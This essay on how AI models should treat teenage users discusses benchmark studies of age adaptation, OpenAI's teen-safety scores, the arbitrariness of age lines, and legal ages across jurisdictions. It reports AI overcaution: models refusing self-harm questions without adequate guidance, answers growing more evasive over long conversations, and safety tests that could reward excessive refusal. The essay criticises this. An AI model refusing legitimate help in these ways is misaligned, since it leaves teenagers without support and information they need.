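The rule on substance use could do harm. The rewrite removes guidance on taking a drug, including advice about doses, which makes sense for someone planning a party. But if a 16-year-old says her friend has already taken several pills, the assistant has to be able to tell her that the amount is dangerous and that she should call an ambulance.

For factual questions, considered choices and distress, rewriting the answer is probably a better default than refusing, which leaves a teenager's legitimate need unmet. The assistant should refuse to give instructions for a starvation diet or a dangerous dare, and then offer something useful. In either case, it should be open about what it has left out, because a 16-year-old who thinks she has the whole answer won't look for the rest.

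### How well models adapt

Even if a company chooses sensible rules, its model may apply them badly. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, measured how much models change their answers for children aged 7 to 11. They put the 500 questions in their test, KIDBench, to 13 models in three ways: with no sign of the user's age, with a hint in the question (such as a mention of a school friend), and with an instruction that gave the user's age range. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, emotional support and suitability for the age.

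A hint raised the average score by 0.89 points, about half the 1.67-point gain from stating the age. The researchers scored every answer as if it were for a child, even when the model had no reason to suspect a child was asking, so the low scores without hints are unsurprising. The smaller gain from hints is more informative, because it shows that the models could write for children but often didn't when they had only a hint. This supports giving the model an explicit signal of age when the company has one.

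Adapting to a child also introduced mistakes. Factual errors appeared in 3.4% of answers without a hint of age and 7.6% with one, perhaps because simplifying is difficult. The models often handled the most serious questions badly. With no hint of age, they refused questions about self-harm without offering adequate guidance 84% of the time. When a question suggested that a parent or relative might be causing the harm, they referred the child to a parent or relative without qualification in about a quarter of answers. Teen rules that recommend talking to a trusted adult need to account for cases where that adult may be the one causing harm.

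Answers also got worse as conversations went on. When a model played a child for five turns in each of 100 scenarios, the quality of the answers fell by up to 0.96 points after the first turn. Stating the child's age raised the scores but didn't slow the decline. The weaker models' scores fell mostly because their answers became more evasive and less supportive, rather than because of harmful content. Scores were also significantly lower in Urdu than in English, Mandarin or Hindi, although several of the stronger models did as well in Urdu as in English. A company that tests its rules only in English could miss this gap.

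None of this automatically applies to teenagers. An answer that suits a 9-year-old would insult many 16-year-olds, so a model that adapts strongly when a user is described as a child might adapt badly when the user is described as a teenager.

*SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses much more than age. It keeps a profile of each adolescent's school performance, family, friends, personality and current mood, and updates it during the conversation. The system uses the profile to look up relevant risks and determines which apply. If any do, it rewrites the teenager's message before the main model receives it and adds guidance on how to answer. In tests on 276 three-turn dialogues with ten invented profiles and nine models, the system reduced harmful answers from 17.10% to 5.27% on average. Without it, harmful answers became more common as the dialogues went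 on, reaching 23% by the third turn.

The profile contributed surprisingly little to this. With Llama-3.1-70B as the main model, the rate was about 18.4% with no protection, 5.27% with the full system, and 6.64% with the profile removed. So roughly nine tenths of the improvement remained when the system had no information about the user's age, family or mood. The profile helped more by the third turn, when removing it raised the rate from 3.91% to 7.61%. Removing the step that assesses which risks apply had a larger effect overall, raising the rate to 9.43%.

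A company should think hard before compiling a record of a 15-year-old's home life and moods for a gain of this size. Reading the conversation carefully seems to achieve most of that gain. Tan and colleagues also tried attaching fixed safety rules to the message instead of rewriting it. This produced slightly fewer harmful answers (4.46%), but also fewer of the best ones, which reject a harmful idea and offer something constructive (13% instead of 22%). Tailoring seems to make answers more helpful, though fixed rules may be enough to prevent harm.

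### Results from OpenAI's own tests

In August 2026 OpenAI began publishing separate results for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card, compares the new model with the one that ChatGPT used before. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well each model kept to OpenAI's rules for teenagers:

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 |
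| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |

OpenAI describes gains in some categories but reports no statistically significant differences from the earlier models. Eating disorders had the lowest score, 0.808, and are one of the areas where the case for a stricter rule is strongest. OpenAI chose difficult cases on purpose, so the score doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles a fifth of ordinary conversations about food. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, most in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and challenges. The company had built teen safety into a later stage of the model's training.

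Progress was less consistent for users in general. In tests where a simulated user keeps pressing the model through a long conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm, down from 0.967 for its predecessor. OpenAI found no such decline when it tried the model with real users.

The under-18 tests measure whether a model stays within limits, and a model could do well on them by refusing too much. OpenAI checks for needless refusals among its users in general, but its under-18 results include no such check. A model can also score well and still give poor answers, such as the missed crisis referrals that the Youth AI Safety Institute found. For example, an answer to a suicidal teenager might pass a test of the limits because it contains no dangerous information, even if it offers no way to get help.

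### Who grades the answers

Language models did most of the grading in these studies, and researchers checked that grading to very different degrees. Tan and colleagues had people grade a tenth of the answers, and those grades matched the model's 98.8% of the time. In An and colleagues' study, two models' grades for rewritten answers correlated only loosely, at between 0.32 and 0.62. Arif and colleagues had a child psychologist review their questions and criteria but did not directly compare the model's scores with experts' scores.

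Even a perfect grader would judge only text, and researchers rarely measure what teenagers do afterwards, such as whether they eat dinner, call a friend or see a doctor. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found that researchers had only proposed remedies for most of the risks. Researchers had built few of the remedies and evaluated fewer still, often measuring technical performance instead of protection from harm. The review covers computing venues, so it may miss trials in medical journals. Torney and Radesky made a similar complaint when ChatGPT for Teens launched, and asked for evidence that OpenAI's safety commitments work.

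The most useful missing study would randomly assign teenagers to receive either rewritten answers or refusals, with proper safeguards, and compare how many in each group understood the risk and sought help. Until someone runs it, estimates of the harms of refusing and of answering will remain partly guesswork.

### One teenage tier or two

Splitting OpenAI's single teenage tier at 16 would accomplish less than it seems to, although the proposal of separate legal ages for calm and heated decisions might suggest such a split.

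The case for restricting even a 14-year-old is weak for factual questions and considered choices, so there is little to relax at 16. The restrictions that the evidence does justify, such as those on dangerous dares and encouraged dependence, concern emotionally charged decisions or attachment that builds slowly. There is no sign that young people become less vulnerable to either at 16. Some estimates put the strongest attraction to risk in the late teens, so a company that relaxed its rules on dangerous challenges at 16 might be doing so at the worst time.

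There is a better case for changing how an assistant answers young users than for changing what it will help them with. An assistant could explain more to a 13-year-old, remind her to check what it tells her, and suggest talking to a parent about a medical decision that a 17-year-old might reasonably make alone. It can do much of this by responding to how she writes and what she already knows, without a rule that changes at 16. If it misjudges her, she gets a slightly oversimplified answer, which is a much smaller error than wrongly refusing to help.

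No one seems to have tested an assistant that treats users differently from age 16. The judges in *CR4T* treated ages 13 to 17 as one group, OpenAI publishes one score for everyone under 18, and KIDBench only goes up to age 11. *SaplingGuard* used ten profiles covering different ages and school stages, and the rate of harmful answers barely varied between them. This hints that finer age tiers would add little, but the evidence is weak because the dialogues were the same for every profile.

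A more serious problem with a single tier is that users lose its protections at 18, when their psychosocial maturity is still rising and they still have the weaknesses that justified those protections. The company can avoid this by applying a rule at every age if adults would lose almost nothing by it, as with the ban on encouraging dependence. But some rules would deny adults something of value, such as a strict but safe diet plan. The company has to lift those rules at some age, even though users' development doesn't change abruptly then.

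## Is any fixed age line arbitrary?

Suppose a company's assistant won't write a strict diet plan for anyone under 18. A girl asks for one the night before she turns 18, and the assistant refuses. She asks again after midnight and gets the plan. If she calls the rule arbitrary, she may mean that nothing about her changed overnight, that the company could just as easily have chosen 17, or that she could have handled the plan at 16.

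Every age line creates an overnight change, so that change can't show that this line is wrong. The fact that the line could have been set at 17 matters only if 17 would have been better. The complaint that the rule was wrong about her at 16 is more serious. It could be a reason to have no age line at all, but only if another way of assessing her would have been more accurate without unacceptable drawbacks.

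### Nothing changes on a birthday

"Mature" is a vague word: it has borderline cases that more facts about the person would not settle. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, Kolber (2021) imagines 100 women lined up by height and asks where the tall ones begin. No woman is noticeably taller than her neighbour, yet the women at the two ends clearly differ in height. Similarly, a child doesn't become an adult on any single day, but it doesn't follow that a 13-year-old and a 30-year-old are equally mature.

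The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that rules have a similar structure. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, discusses Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule has a core of clear applications, such as cars, and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones, such as roller skates. A rule that allowed diet plans for anyone "mature enough" would have a very large penumbra. "Aged 18 or over" has almost none, but it makes a user's treatment change suddenly at midnight on their 18th birthday. A line at 17 or 25 would also create a sudden change, so the girl's complaint is not a reason to prefer one age over another. It is still a reason not to make too much depend on one birthday.

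### The line could have been elsewhere

Kolber points out that nobody can say where "tall" begins without knowing the purpose, because the answer is different for reaching a top shelf than for playing professional basketball. Given a purpose, some places for the line are better than others. An age line is therefore arbitrary in a damaging way if the company can't say what the line is for.

American law already sets the line between child and adult at different ages for different purposes. *The Legal Regulation of Adolescence* notes that a 20-year-old student cannot legally drink alcohol, while an elementary school child charged with a crime can face the adult justice system. Varying the age by purpose isn't inconsistent in itself, though it is hard to think of a purpose that would justify trying a young child as an adult.

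*Age is Arbitrary*, a 2016 discussion paper from the children's rights group CRIN (Child Rights International Network), accepts two reasons for a minimum age. It can protect children from significant harm, or it can set an age from which everyone counts as capable, so that young people don't each have to prove it. CRIN wants a minimum of 18 for joining the armed forces, where the danger is obvious, but no minimum for making a complaint, choosing a religion, or getting information and advice.

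This is a campaign group's position, and it doesn't settle what counts as advice from a chatbot, but the test is useful for a company. An age line for strict diet plans has a protective purpose, while one for explaining how dieting works has very little, whether it is set at 18 or 16.

Even an age line with a good purpose could usually move a little without much loss. *Adulthood in Law and Culture* notes that American states lowered their age of majority from 21 to 18, and argues that 18 still fits individual development badly. If so, lawmakers should consider moving the line or setting separate ones for different decisions, but it doesn't follow that they should have no line at all.

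### The line misjudges individuals

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, treats this problem as inherent in rules. A rule rests on a generalisation, such as that people under 16 don't drive responsibly, and officials apply it even in cases where the generalisation is false. A minimum driving age is therefore *over-inclusive*, because it restricts people who don't need the protection, such as a careful 15-year-old, and *under-inclusive*, because it fails to protect people who do, such as a reckless 17-year-old.

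The alternative is to decide each case on its merits, using the generalisation only as a rule of thumb. Lawyers often call an instruction like this a *standard*. "Drive prudently" is a standard, whereas "do not exceed 55 miles per hour" is a rule. Montana once replaced its fixed speed limits with a requirement to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way. According to Schauer's later book *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, drivers, police officers and judges disagreed so much about what this meant that the state's supreme court struck down the requirement as too vague.

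Montana's trouble fits the economic analysis in *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992). Rules usually take more effort to write, because someone has to work out the content in advance. Standards take more effort to use, because everyone has to interpret them, and people are less likely to comply with a requirement they can't easily work out. An AI assistant can apply a standard to millions of conversations far more cheaply than courts could, but a teenager and her parents still can't tell beforehand what it will decide.

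Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A company can reduce errors by writing a more detailed rule, without leaving the assistant to judge who is mature. For instance, the rule might limit strict diet plans but not facts about nutrition.

A fixed age also limits the power of whoever would otherwise judge a young person's capacity. CRIN calls age "an arbitrary way of determining capacity" but still wants minimum ages for some decisions, because without them an adult who doubted a young person's capacity could keep demanding proof of it. For medical treatment, it recommends setting an age above which everyone may decide for themselves and assessing younger patients individually, as English doctors do under the *Gillick* test. UNICEF's *Growing with Rights* (2026) likewise says that age alone is never an adequate proxy for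 a child's actual capacities, but that fixed legal ages are necessary in some contexts.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Take 100 people at each age from 13 to 18, and suppose that the following numbers can safely make some decision for themselves:

| Age | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people out of 100 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 90 |

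A line at 16 lets everyone aged 16 or over decide. It wrongly permits 65 people (35 aged 16, 20 aged 17 and 10 aged 18) and wrongly restricts 105 capable people (20 aged 13, 35 aged 14 and 50 aged 15). The next table compares this line with lines at 14 and 18. Its last three columns total the errors, first counting both kinds equally and then counting one kind four times as heavily as the other.

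| Line at | Wrongly permitted | Wrongly restricted | Total, equal costs | Total, permission four times worse | Total, restriction four times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 180 | 20 | 200 | 740 | 260 |
| 16 | 65 | 105 | 170 | 365 | 485 |
| 18 | 10 | 250 | 260 | 290 | 1,010 |

If wrongly permitting someone is as bad as wrongly restricting someone, 16 is the best of the three lines. The best line is 18 if wrongly permitting someone is four times as bad, and 14 if wrongly restricting someone is four times as bad.

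There is a general formula behind these results. Letting an age group decide is worthwhile when the share of capable people in it is greater than

cost of wrongful permission ÷ (cost of wrongful permission + cost of wrongful restriction).

If wrongful permission and wrongful restriction are equally bad, the required share is one half. It rises to four fifths if wrongful permission is four times worse, and falls to one fifth if wrongful restriction is four times worse. Exactly half of the 15-year-olds are capable, so if the two errors are equally bad, a line at 15 produces the same total harm as a line at 16. The choice between those ages is arbitrary but harmless, though a line at 18 would be much worse than either.

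Developmental science can show how many people are capable at each age, but not how much weight to give each kind of mistake. Two people could agree on every figure in the first table and still want lines four years apart, because one worries more about teenagers who get hurt and the other about teenagers who get turned away. That disagreement is about values, so a company that attributes its age line to science alone is hiding the value judgment behind it.

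The weights should also vary with the request. A wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful answer when the request is about emergency contraception, but less when it is about a starvation diet. A single age line for every topic would require the same weights for all of them, which is very hard to defend.

Ability comes in degrees, but the example sorts everyone into capable and incapable. In real cases, someone has to decide how much ability is enough, and that is partly a value judgement too. The example also leaves out reasons for restriction that don't depend on competence, such as Franklin-Hall's argument about stages of life.

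### Could an assistant judge maturity from conversation?

Even the best age line in the example misclassifies 170 of 600 people, or 28%. An assistant that worked out each user's maturity from their messages might do better, and it would answer the girl who was ready at 16. But it would have to be accurate, and it would raise problems of privacy, manipulation and unequal treatment that using a birth date largely avoids.

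If wrongful permission and wrongful restriction are equally bad, the assistant would have to misjudge fewer than 28% of users to beat the best fixed age line. If it was equally likely to misjudge capable and incapable people, the limit would fall to about 21% when wrongful permission is four times worse than wrongful restriction, and to about 16% when wrongful restriction is four times worse. Nobody seems to have shown that an assistant can judge teenagers this accurately, and it would be hard to show because researchers don't agree on a measure of maturity to check its judgments against.

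A well-written message suggests that the writer can reason and has a good vocabulary, but it is much weaker evidence that she will restrain herself when a classmate mocks her. Most of the justified restrictions exist because young people struggle with that kind of self-restraint. A test based on writing would probably pass an articulate 13-year-old too easily and might fail a 17-year-old with dyslexia.

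Judging people individually isn't always more accurate than using a category. According to a review of Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, he argues that a formula based on relevant factors often predicts better than an individual judgment, for example about whether an offender will commit another crime. The argument applies only partly here, since an AI system that scored maturity would be closer to a complicated formula than to a judge.

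A birth date reveals one fact about a user. A judgement of maturity would draw on her moods, her family and how she copes with stress, and a more accurate judgement would probably need more of this information. The company would in effect be psychologically assessing a child who had only asked about calories. *SaplingGuard*'s detailed profiles of adolescents added fairly little protection beyond what the conversation provided, a small benefit for so much personal information. If maturity replaced age altogether, the company would have to assess its adult users as well.

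Users would also learn how to sound mature. If mentioning a dietitian or writing in long sentences unlocked the diet plan, teenagers would soon tell each other, and those who most wanted the plan would try hardest. People have reasons to misstate their age as well. *Legal Age* (Boni-Saenz, 2022) describes Emile Ratelband, a Dutchman who asked a court in 2018 to change his legal age from 69 to 49, partly because he expected to do better on the dating app Tinder. The court refused. It could compare his claim with his date of birth, but a company has no such record for checking whether a user is mature. Users can lie to systems that estimate age, and those systems make mistakes, but a person's age is a matter of fact.

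The risk of unequal treatment may be the strongest objection. Two 15-year-olds could ask the same question and get different answers because one has highly educated parents and the other is writing in her second language. An assistant that mistook polished prose for maturity would tend to favour teenagers who already have the most help.

American law gives reason for caution about defending such a system with statistics. In *Statistical Discrimination*, Starr (2023) writes that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let generalisations about groups excuse otherwise illegal discrimination, but that statistical discrimination is still common. For instance, some medical algorithms that use race make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms. *Differences That Make a Difference*, a chapter on profiling by computer, argues that even a statistically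 sound profile can be objectionable, though it doesn't treat statistical profiling as wrong in itself. The chapter describes discrimination as a social practice that places unreasonable burdens on people.

By that standard, an age line has an advantage. It also generalises about a group, but everyone who lives long enough leaves that group. A 15-year-old will be 18 in three years, having faced the same restriction as everybody else. A teenager whom the system marks down for her dialect or disability may still be marked down at 25.

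Applied consistently, the method would also restrict adults who seemed immature, and Godwin's examples suggest that few people would accept this. Schauer notes a similar asymmetry in how people treat rules. Letting a guide dog into a restaurant despite a "no dogs" sign seems a smaller use of authority than extending the ban to bears.

These objections apply when the assistant's impression of a user's maturity decides whether she gets help at all, but they are much weaker when it affects only how much the assistant explains.

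### Gradual tiers

Another proposal keeps age but makes its effects more gradual. Stanford Law School's essay on social media, *No Single Age Fits All*, argues that any single threshold covers some people it shouldn't and misses some it should, because people develop gradually. It recommends rules that adapt particular platform features to users' stages of development. It cites TikTok as a company already moving this way, since TikTok turns off push notifications at 9 p.m. for users aged 13 to 15 and at 10 p.m. for those aged 16 and 17.

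That arrangement is sensible and makes the change at each age less abrupt, but it still has lines at 16 and 18. A girl gets an extra hour of notifications the day she turns 16, although nothing else about her has changed. The essay accepts that platforms would still need to know users' approximate ages, and that where to put a threshold remains a policy choice.

Softening an age line still helps, because it reduces the harm from putting the line in the wrong place. Kolber calls a law "smooth" when a small change in the facts makes a small change in the result, and "bumpy" when a small change sometimes makes a dramatic difference and sometimes none. Under an old American rule about accidents, an injured person who was even slightly at fault could lose all compensation. Most states now reduce the payment in proportion to the fault, so misjudging the fault slightly changes the payment only slightly.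 Similarly, if TikTok's line is a year too late, a 16-year-old loses an hour of notifications each evening, whereas a ban that ends a year too late keeps her off the whole service.

Adding tiers doesn't always reduce harm, however. In the invented example where both kinds of error are equally harmful, a middle tier could give 15- and 16-year-olds a limited version of whatever is at stake, while younger users get nothing and older users get everything. If the limited version halves the harm of each error, the total is 185, which is worse than the 170 from a single line at 16. The middle tier halves the harm to the 15- and 16-year-olds whom the single line would misclassify, but it partly fails the rest. If the limited version cuts the harm of each error to a quarter, the total falls to 135. A middle tier is therefore useful only when it removes most of the danger and capable users lose little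 by it.

An assistant can often meet that condition without adding tiers, by withholding only the strict plan from the girl at 17 and helping her with the rest. She could still get the plan at midnight but not an hour earlier, but the change in the help she receives would be much smaller.

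## Which legal ages differ between jurisdictions, and what is each for?

Most legal systems have several age lines, so a company that took its age line for diet plans from the law would still have to choose one. In Scotland, a 16-year-old can sign a binding contract, vote for the Scottish Parliament and refuse an operation, but shops may not sell her wine. In Mississippi, she would count as a minor for many purposes until she turned 21.

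The table below gives general rules and leaves out most exceptions. Official texts or dated reports support Japan's ages for majority, consent, alcohol and voting, the unusual ages of majority in Scotland and three American states, and the British voting ages as of November 2026. Most other entries give the commonly reported rule, and anyone relying on one should check the current statute.

| Jurisdiction | Majority | Sexual consent | Medical consent | Buying alcohol | Voting |
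|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 18 | 16 | 16, or earlier if competent | 18 | 18 |
| Scotland | 18, but legal capacity at 16 | 16 | 16, or earlier if competent | 18 | 18; 16 in Scottish elections |
| Ireland | 18 | 17 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| France | 18 | 15 | 18, with exceptions such as contraception | 18 | 18 |
| Germany | 18 | 14 | No fixed age; depends on understanding | 16 for beer and wine, 18 for spirits | 18; 16 in European elections |
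| Japan | 18 | 16 | No general statutory age | 20 | 18 |
| California | 18 | 18 | 18; 12 for some services | 21 | 18 |
| Alabama | 19 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Nebraska | 19 | 16 | 19; 18 for mental health care | 21 | 18 |
| Mississippi | 21, but 18 for property contracts | 16 | Varies with the treatment and the patient's understanding | 21 | 18 |

### What each age is for

The age of majority mainly determines when a person can make legally binding commitments. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *The Act Partially Amending the Civil Code (Related to Age of Majority)*, defines it as the age at which a person can make a contract without a parent's consent and is no longer under parental authority. Being able to cancel a contract gives a young person some protection from bad deals, but it also gives landlords and lenders a reason to refuse her.

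The UK Parliament's *Age of Legal Capacity (Scotland) Act 1991* sets a compromise for Scotland. People can make contracts from 16, but until they turn 21 they can ask a court to cancel a deal they made at 16 or 17. They have to show that a prudent adult in their position wouldn't have agreed to it, and that it has caused them substantial harm or probably will. They lose this right if they obtained the deal by lying about their age. A cautious seller can ask a court to approve the deal in advance. The law therefore lets a 16-year-old rent a flat or take out a loan, while giving her a way to undo a serious mistake.

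A high age of majority can also protect young people. *Miss. Code § 1-3-27* defines a minor as anyone under 21, except in statutes about property contracts, where the age is 18. According to FindLaw, an 18-year-old in Mississippi can also take out a mortgage and make binding contracts to invest in stocks. But the state gives young people extra time to bring some lawsuits, and the Fifth Circuit (2013), a federal appeals court, noted that this protection covers anyone under 21.

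An age of sexual consent protects young people from exploitation by restricting what others may do to them. If the young person is below that age, a prosecutor generally doesn't have to prove that they were coerced or said no. Reaching the age doesn't mean that a person is ready for sex, and it gives nobody a right to sex with them. The age of consent also never changes how an assistant may behave towards a minor.

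Ages of medical consent concern control over one's own body. England and Scotland both use 16, though younger patients who understand the treatment may also be able to consent. According to CoramBAAF, a British adoption and fostering organisation, Scots law gives 16-year-olds an adult's right to refuse treatment as well as accept it, while parents in England and Wales keep some rights until 18. Hilary, the imaginary 16-year-old who refuses a blood transfusion, would have a much stronger legal position in Scotland than in England.

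Minimum drinking ages serve public health by protecting both young drinkers and other road users. Teenagers lose fairly little by waiting, and alcohol can harm an 18-year-old who is able to understand a loan agreement, which helps to explain why some governments set the drinking age above the age of majority. In the United States, Congress pushed states towards 21 in 1984 by threatening to withhold highway money from those with a lower age. IZA World of Labor's *Japan changes its definition of adulthood* reports that Japan kept the minimum age for drinking, smoking and gambling at 20 when it lowered its age of majority to 18.

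Voting ages determine who gets a political voice. Competence matters less for voting than for signing a contract, because one foolish vote does little damage and nobody tests adults before they vote. Voting is also a fairly calm decision, since voters have weeks to think and mark their ballots in private. A voting age of 16 would therefore be easy to defend if developmental science were the only consideration.

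### Ages that fit together and ages that do not

In Japan a person reaches the age of sexual consent at 16, can sign a contract at 18 and can buy beer at 20. These ages are consistent with each other because exploitation, debt and alcohol are different dangers, and delaying each freedom has different disadvantages. Scotland lets a child make a will at 12, which makes sense because a will takes effect only after death and the child can change it at any time before then.

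A company that wants to use a legal age for strict diet plans would first have to decide whether a diet plan is more like medical treatment or alcohol. In Scotland, the age would be 16 for medical treatment or 18 for alcohol. In California, it would be 18 or 21.

Some combinations of legal ages are much harder to defend. In Nebraska the age of majority is 19, but the National Center for Youth Law's *Minor Consent and Confidentiality* (2024) notes that an 18-year-old can sign a binding contract and consent to mental health services. She generally still counts as a minor for other medical care. An 18-year-old in Omaha can therefore sign a 30-year mortgage and start therapy for depression, but may need a parent's permission to have a doctor treat her knee.

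It is hard to think of a purpose that explains this pattern. If 18-year-olds lacked the judgement for medical decisions, it would be strange to let them consent to therapy, and if the reason were parents' financial responsibility, it would be even stranger to let them take out a mortgage. More likely, legislators kept 19 as the default and made exceptions when particular problems came to their attention.

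Five Nebraska senators proposed another exception. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1161* (2026) would have let 18-year-olds make their own health care decisions, unless a juvenile court had placed them in state custody. It would also have let people under 19 make these decisions if they were pregnant or had a child under eight. LegiPlex's *Nebraska 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* records that the bill failed on 17 April.

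Alabama also sets different ages for different purposes. Its age of majority is 19, but an 18-year-old can make a binding contract, and the Alabama Legislature's *SB106* (2019) restates an older rule that lets people take out a college loan at 17. The loan rule is practical because many students enrol before they turn 19. It is hard to justify as protection, because a college loan may be the largest debt a young person has ever taken on.

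### What an age of sexual consent leaves open

Suppose a 15-year-old in Japan asks an assistant whether a relationship with someone older is legal. Answering only that the age of consent is 16 would leave out most of what she needs to know.

Many countries have a *close-in-age exemption*, which exempts consensual relationships between young people of similar ages from criminal law. The BBC's *Japan redefines rape and raises age of consent in landmark move* explains that sex with a 13- to 15-year-old in Japan is automatically an offence only if the other person is at least five years older. France also uses a five-year gap for adults' relationships with people under 15. In Ireland, someone less than two years older than a 15- or 16-year-old may have a defence if they neither held authority over the younger person nor exploited them. California has no general exemption, so two 17-year-olds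 who have sex can both be breaking the law, though a small age difference makes the offence less serious.

These exemptions are harder to explain than they look. Officials drafting the Japanese reform asked why, if people under 16 lack the ability to consent, sex between two 15-year-olds should be lawful. Japan's Ministry of Justice (2022) published the debate in *Minutes of the Ninth Meeting of the Criminal Law (Sexual Offences) Subcommittee*. The subcommittee had divided the ability to consent into three parts:

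1. recognising that an act is sexual
2. understanding how it may affect oneself
3. responding properly to another person's advances

Saito, a member who spoke from psychology, thought that younger teenagers often have the first ability but not enough of the other two. Saito told the officials in reply that the third ability depends on who is making the advance, because a 14-year-old may be able to refuse another 14-year-old but not an adult. A second member, Konishi, agreed about the third ability but pointed out that understanding the consequences for oneself does not depend on the partner's age.

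That concession leaves a gap in the argument. A 14-year-old who doesn't understand the risks of pregnancy doesn't understand them any better when her boyfriend is also 14. Another participant, Hasegawa, suggested that the exemption was really a decision by society not to punish such couples. This seems right, and it is a good reason, because prosecuting two 15-year-olds would often harm the people the law exists to protect.

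The subcommittee also disagreed about the size of the gap. Saito preferred three years, partly because a middle-school pupil finds it very hard to defy someone in high school. Konishi settled on five, reasoning that a 13-year-old and an 18-year-old could never be equals, but regretted that this would leave out some victims. Hashizume, a lawyer on the panel, explained that a rule based only on age can cover only relationships that are never equal, so it can't include an age gap at which only 80% of relationships are unequal.

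A relationship inside the five-year gap may therefore still be exploitative, and force or intimidation remains a crime at any age. The Constitutional Democratic Party of Japan published a draft parliamentary resolution stating that a gap of less than five years does not mean that two people are equals. An assistant that told a 14-year-old her 18-year-old boyfriend was "within the limit" would give her dangerously incomplete information.

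Laws also commonly add protections when the adult has authority over the young person. In England the age of consent is 16, but a teacher commits an offence by having sex with a 17-year-old pupil at the same school. German law has extra protections for young people in an adult's care, and a separate offence for people over 21 who exploit the inability of someone under 16 to make their own sexual decisions. Shinginza's outline of Japan's 2017 Penal Code reform describes an offence that protects everyone under 18 from sexual acts by a guardian who takes advantage of that position. According to ABS-CBN's *Japan raises age of consent from 13 to 16 years old*, some people regard regional bans on "lewd" acts with minors as raising the Japanese age of consent to 18 in practice.

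These rules fit the research on decisions made under emotional or social pressure better than a single age does. A 17-year-old who reasons as well as an adult may still find it very hard to refuse someone who controls her grades or home. If she asks an assistant about a relationship with her coach, the assistant can help by explaining that the coach's position may make the relationship illegal, that the coach is responsible for it, and where she can get confidential help.

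### Sexual images

Laws on sexual images generally protect everyone under 18, whatever the local age of consent. In Germany, the age of consent is 14, but a sexual photograph of a 17-year-old can still be illegal.

Three important legal texts take this approach, with some differences:

| Law | Who counts as a minor | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) | Anyone under 18 | A country may choose a lower age, but not below 16 |
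| EU directive on child sexual abuse (2011) | Anyone under 18 | Countries may exempt some images that young people over the age of consent make and keep privately, with their consent and without abuse |
| US federal law on sexual images | Anyone under 18 | No exemption for reaching the age of consent |

The European Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in 2024, so a company should check which version is in force. American federal law shows most clearly that the age of consent and the age for sexual images are separate. Its offence of sexual abuse of a minor covers 12- to 15-year-olds when the other person is at least four years older, but its rules on sexual images protect people until 18.

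The higher age for images makes sense because the danger from an image continues after it is taken. A teenager who ends a relationship can't take back a photograph that others have copied, and someone may use it to threaten her years later. The evidence that young people discount the future heavily is relevant, but the permanence of the harm would be a good reason for the rule even if teenagers were as farsighted as adults.

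Japanese law has both kinds of age. The Leaflet, an Indian legal publication, reports that Japan prohibits pornography depicting people under 18. The 2023 reform added offences with a lower age. Japan's Ministry of Justice warns in a pamphlet that it is now a crime to ask someone under 16 to take and send a sexual image, with the same five-year age gap applying to 13- to 15-year-olds. A 15-year-old being pressed for pictures may not know that the request itself can be an offence, and an assistant could help her a good deal by telling her.

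The assistant should never create sexual content involving anyone under 18, regardless of these local differences. The Budapest Convention and the EU directive both cover some realistic images of children who don't exist, so a company can't rely on the absence of a real victim.

### Did science move the lines?

Japan lowered its age of majority from 20 to 18 in April 2022 and raised its age of sexual consent from 13 to 16 in July 2023. The changes are compatible because signing a lease and resisting an adult's advances require different abilities, but a single discovery about when people mature could not have led to both.

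Japan's old age of majority, 20, had little to do with psychology. The Ministry of Justice traces it to the Civil Code of 1896 and, before that, apparently to a government proclamation of 1876. The ministry's stated reason for lowering the age to 18 was that letting 18- and 19-year-olds make decisions about their own lives would encourage them to take part in society. IZA World of Labor also mentions the hope of invigorating an ageing country with a falling birth rate. ROK Drop's *Japan Lowers Age of Adulthood from 20 to 18 Years Old* describes a ministry pamphlet that cited keeping in step with countries such as the United States and France.

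On the same day, Japan raised the minimum age at which women could marry from 16 to 18, the same as for men, to make the sexes equal. Lawmakers also kept 20 as the age of adulthood in criminal justice, as *Criminal Majority in Japan* explains, but widened the range of serious offences for which family courts normally send 18- and 19-year-olds to adult courts. This distinction looks more like a political compromise than a response to evidence about self-control, though such evidence might have justified it.

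The pressure to raise Japan's age of consent came mainly from the public. PBS's *Japan raises the age of sexual consent to 16 from 13* attributes the reform to outrage over acquittals in sexual abuse cases and over sexual images taken without consent. The Japan Times (2023) adds that the government wanted to meet international standards and match other Group of Seven members, such as Britain and Canada.

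Experts influenced the details. But when an official asked Saito whether the choice of 16 rested on psychology or on experience of society, Saito said it was some of both. Saito said that psychologists rarely divide people by age, and emphasised that children under 16 are mostly in compulsory education, can't support themselves and have few choices. Konishi said that asking how a 15-year-old differs from a 16-year-old makes no sense in psychological terms, and treated age as a simple substitute for the vulnerability the law was trying to address.

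The research that puts adult-level reasoning at about 16 concerns calm decisions, so it does not vindicate the new age. Responding to an older person's advances is closer to the pressured decisions in which young people are still improving after 18. Saito told the subcommittee that many 17- and 18-year-olds also fail to fend off advances from someone more powerful. On the psychological evidence alone, 16 could be too low, but it is a reasonable compromise between protecting young people and not criminalising their relationships.

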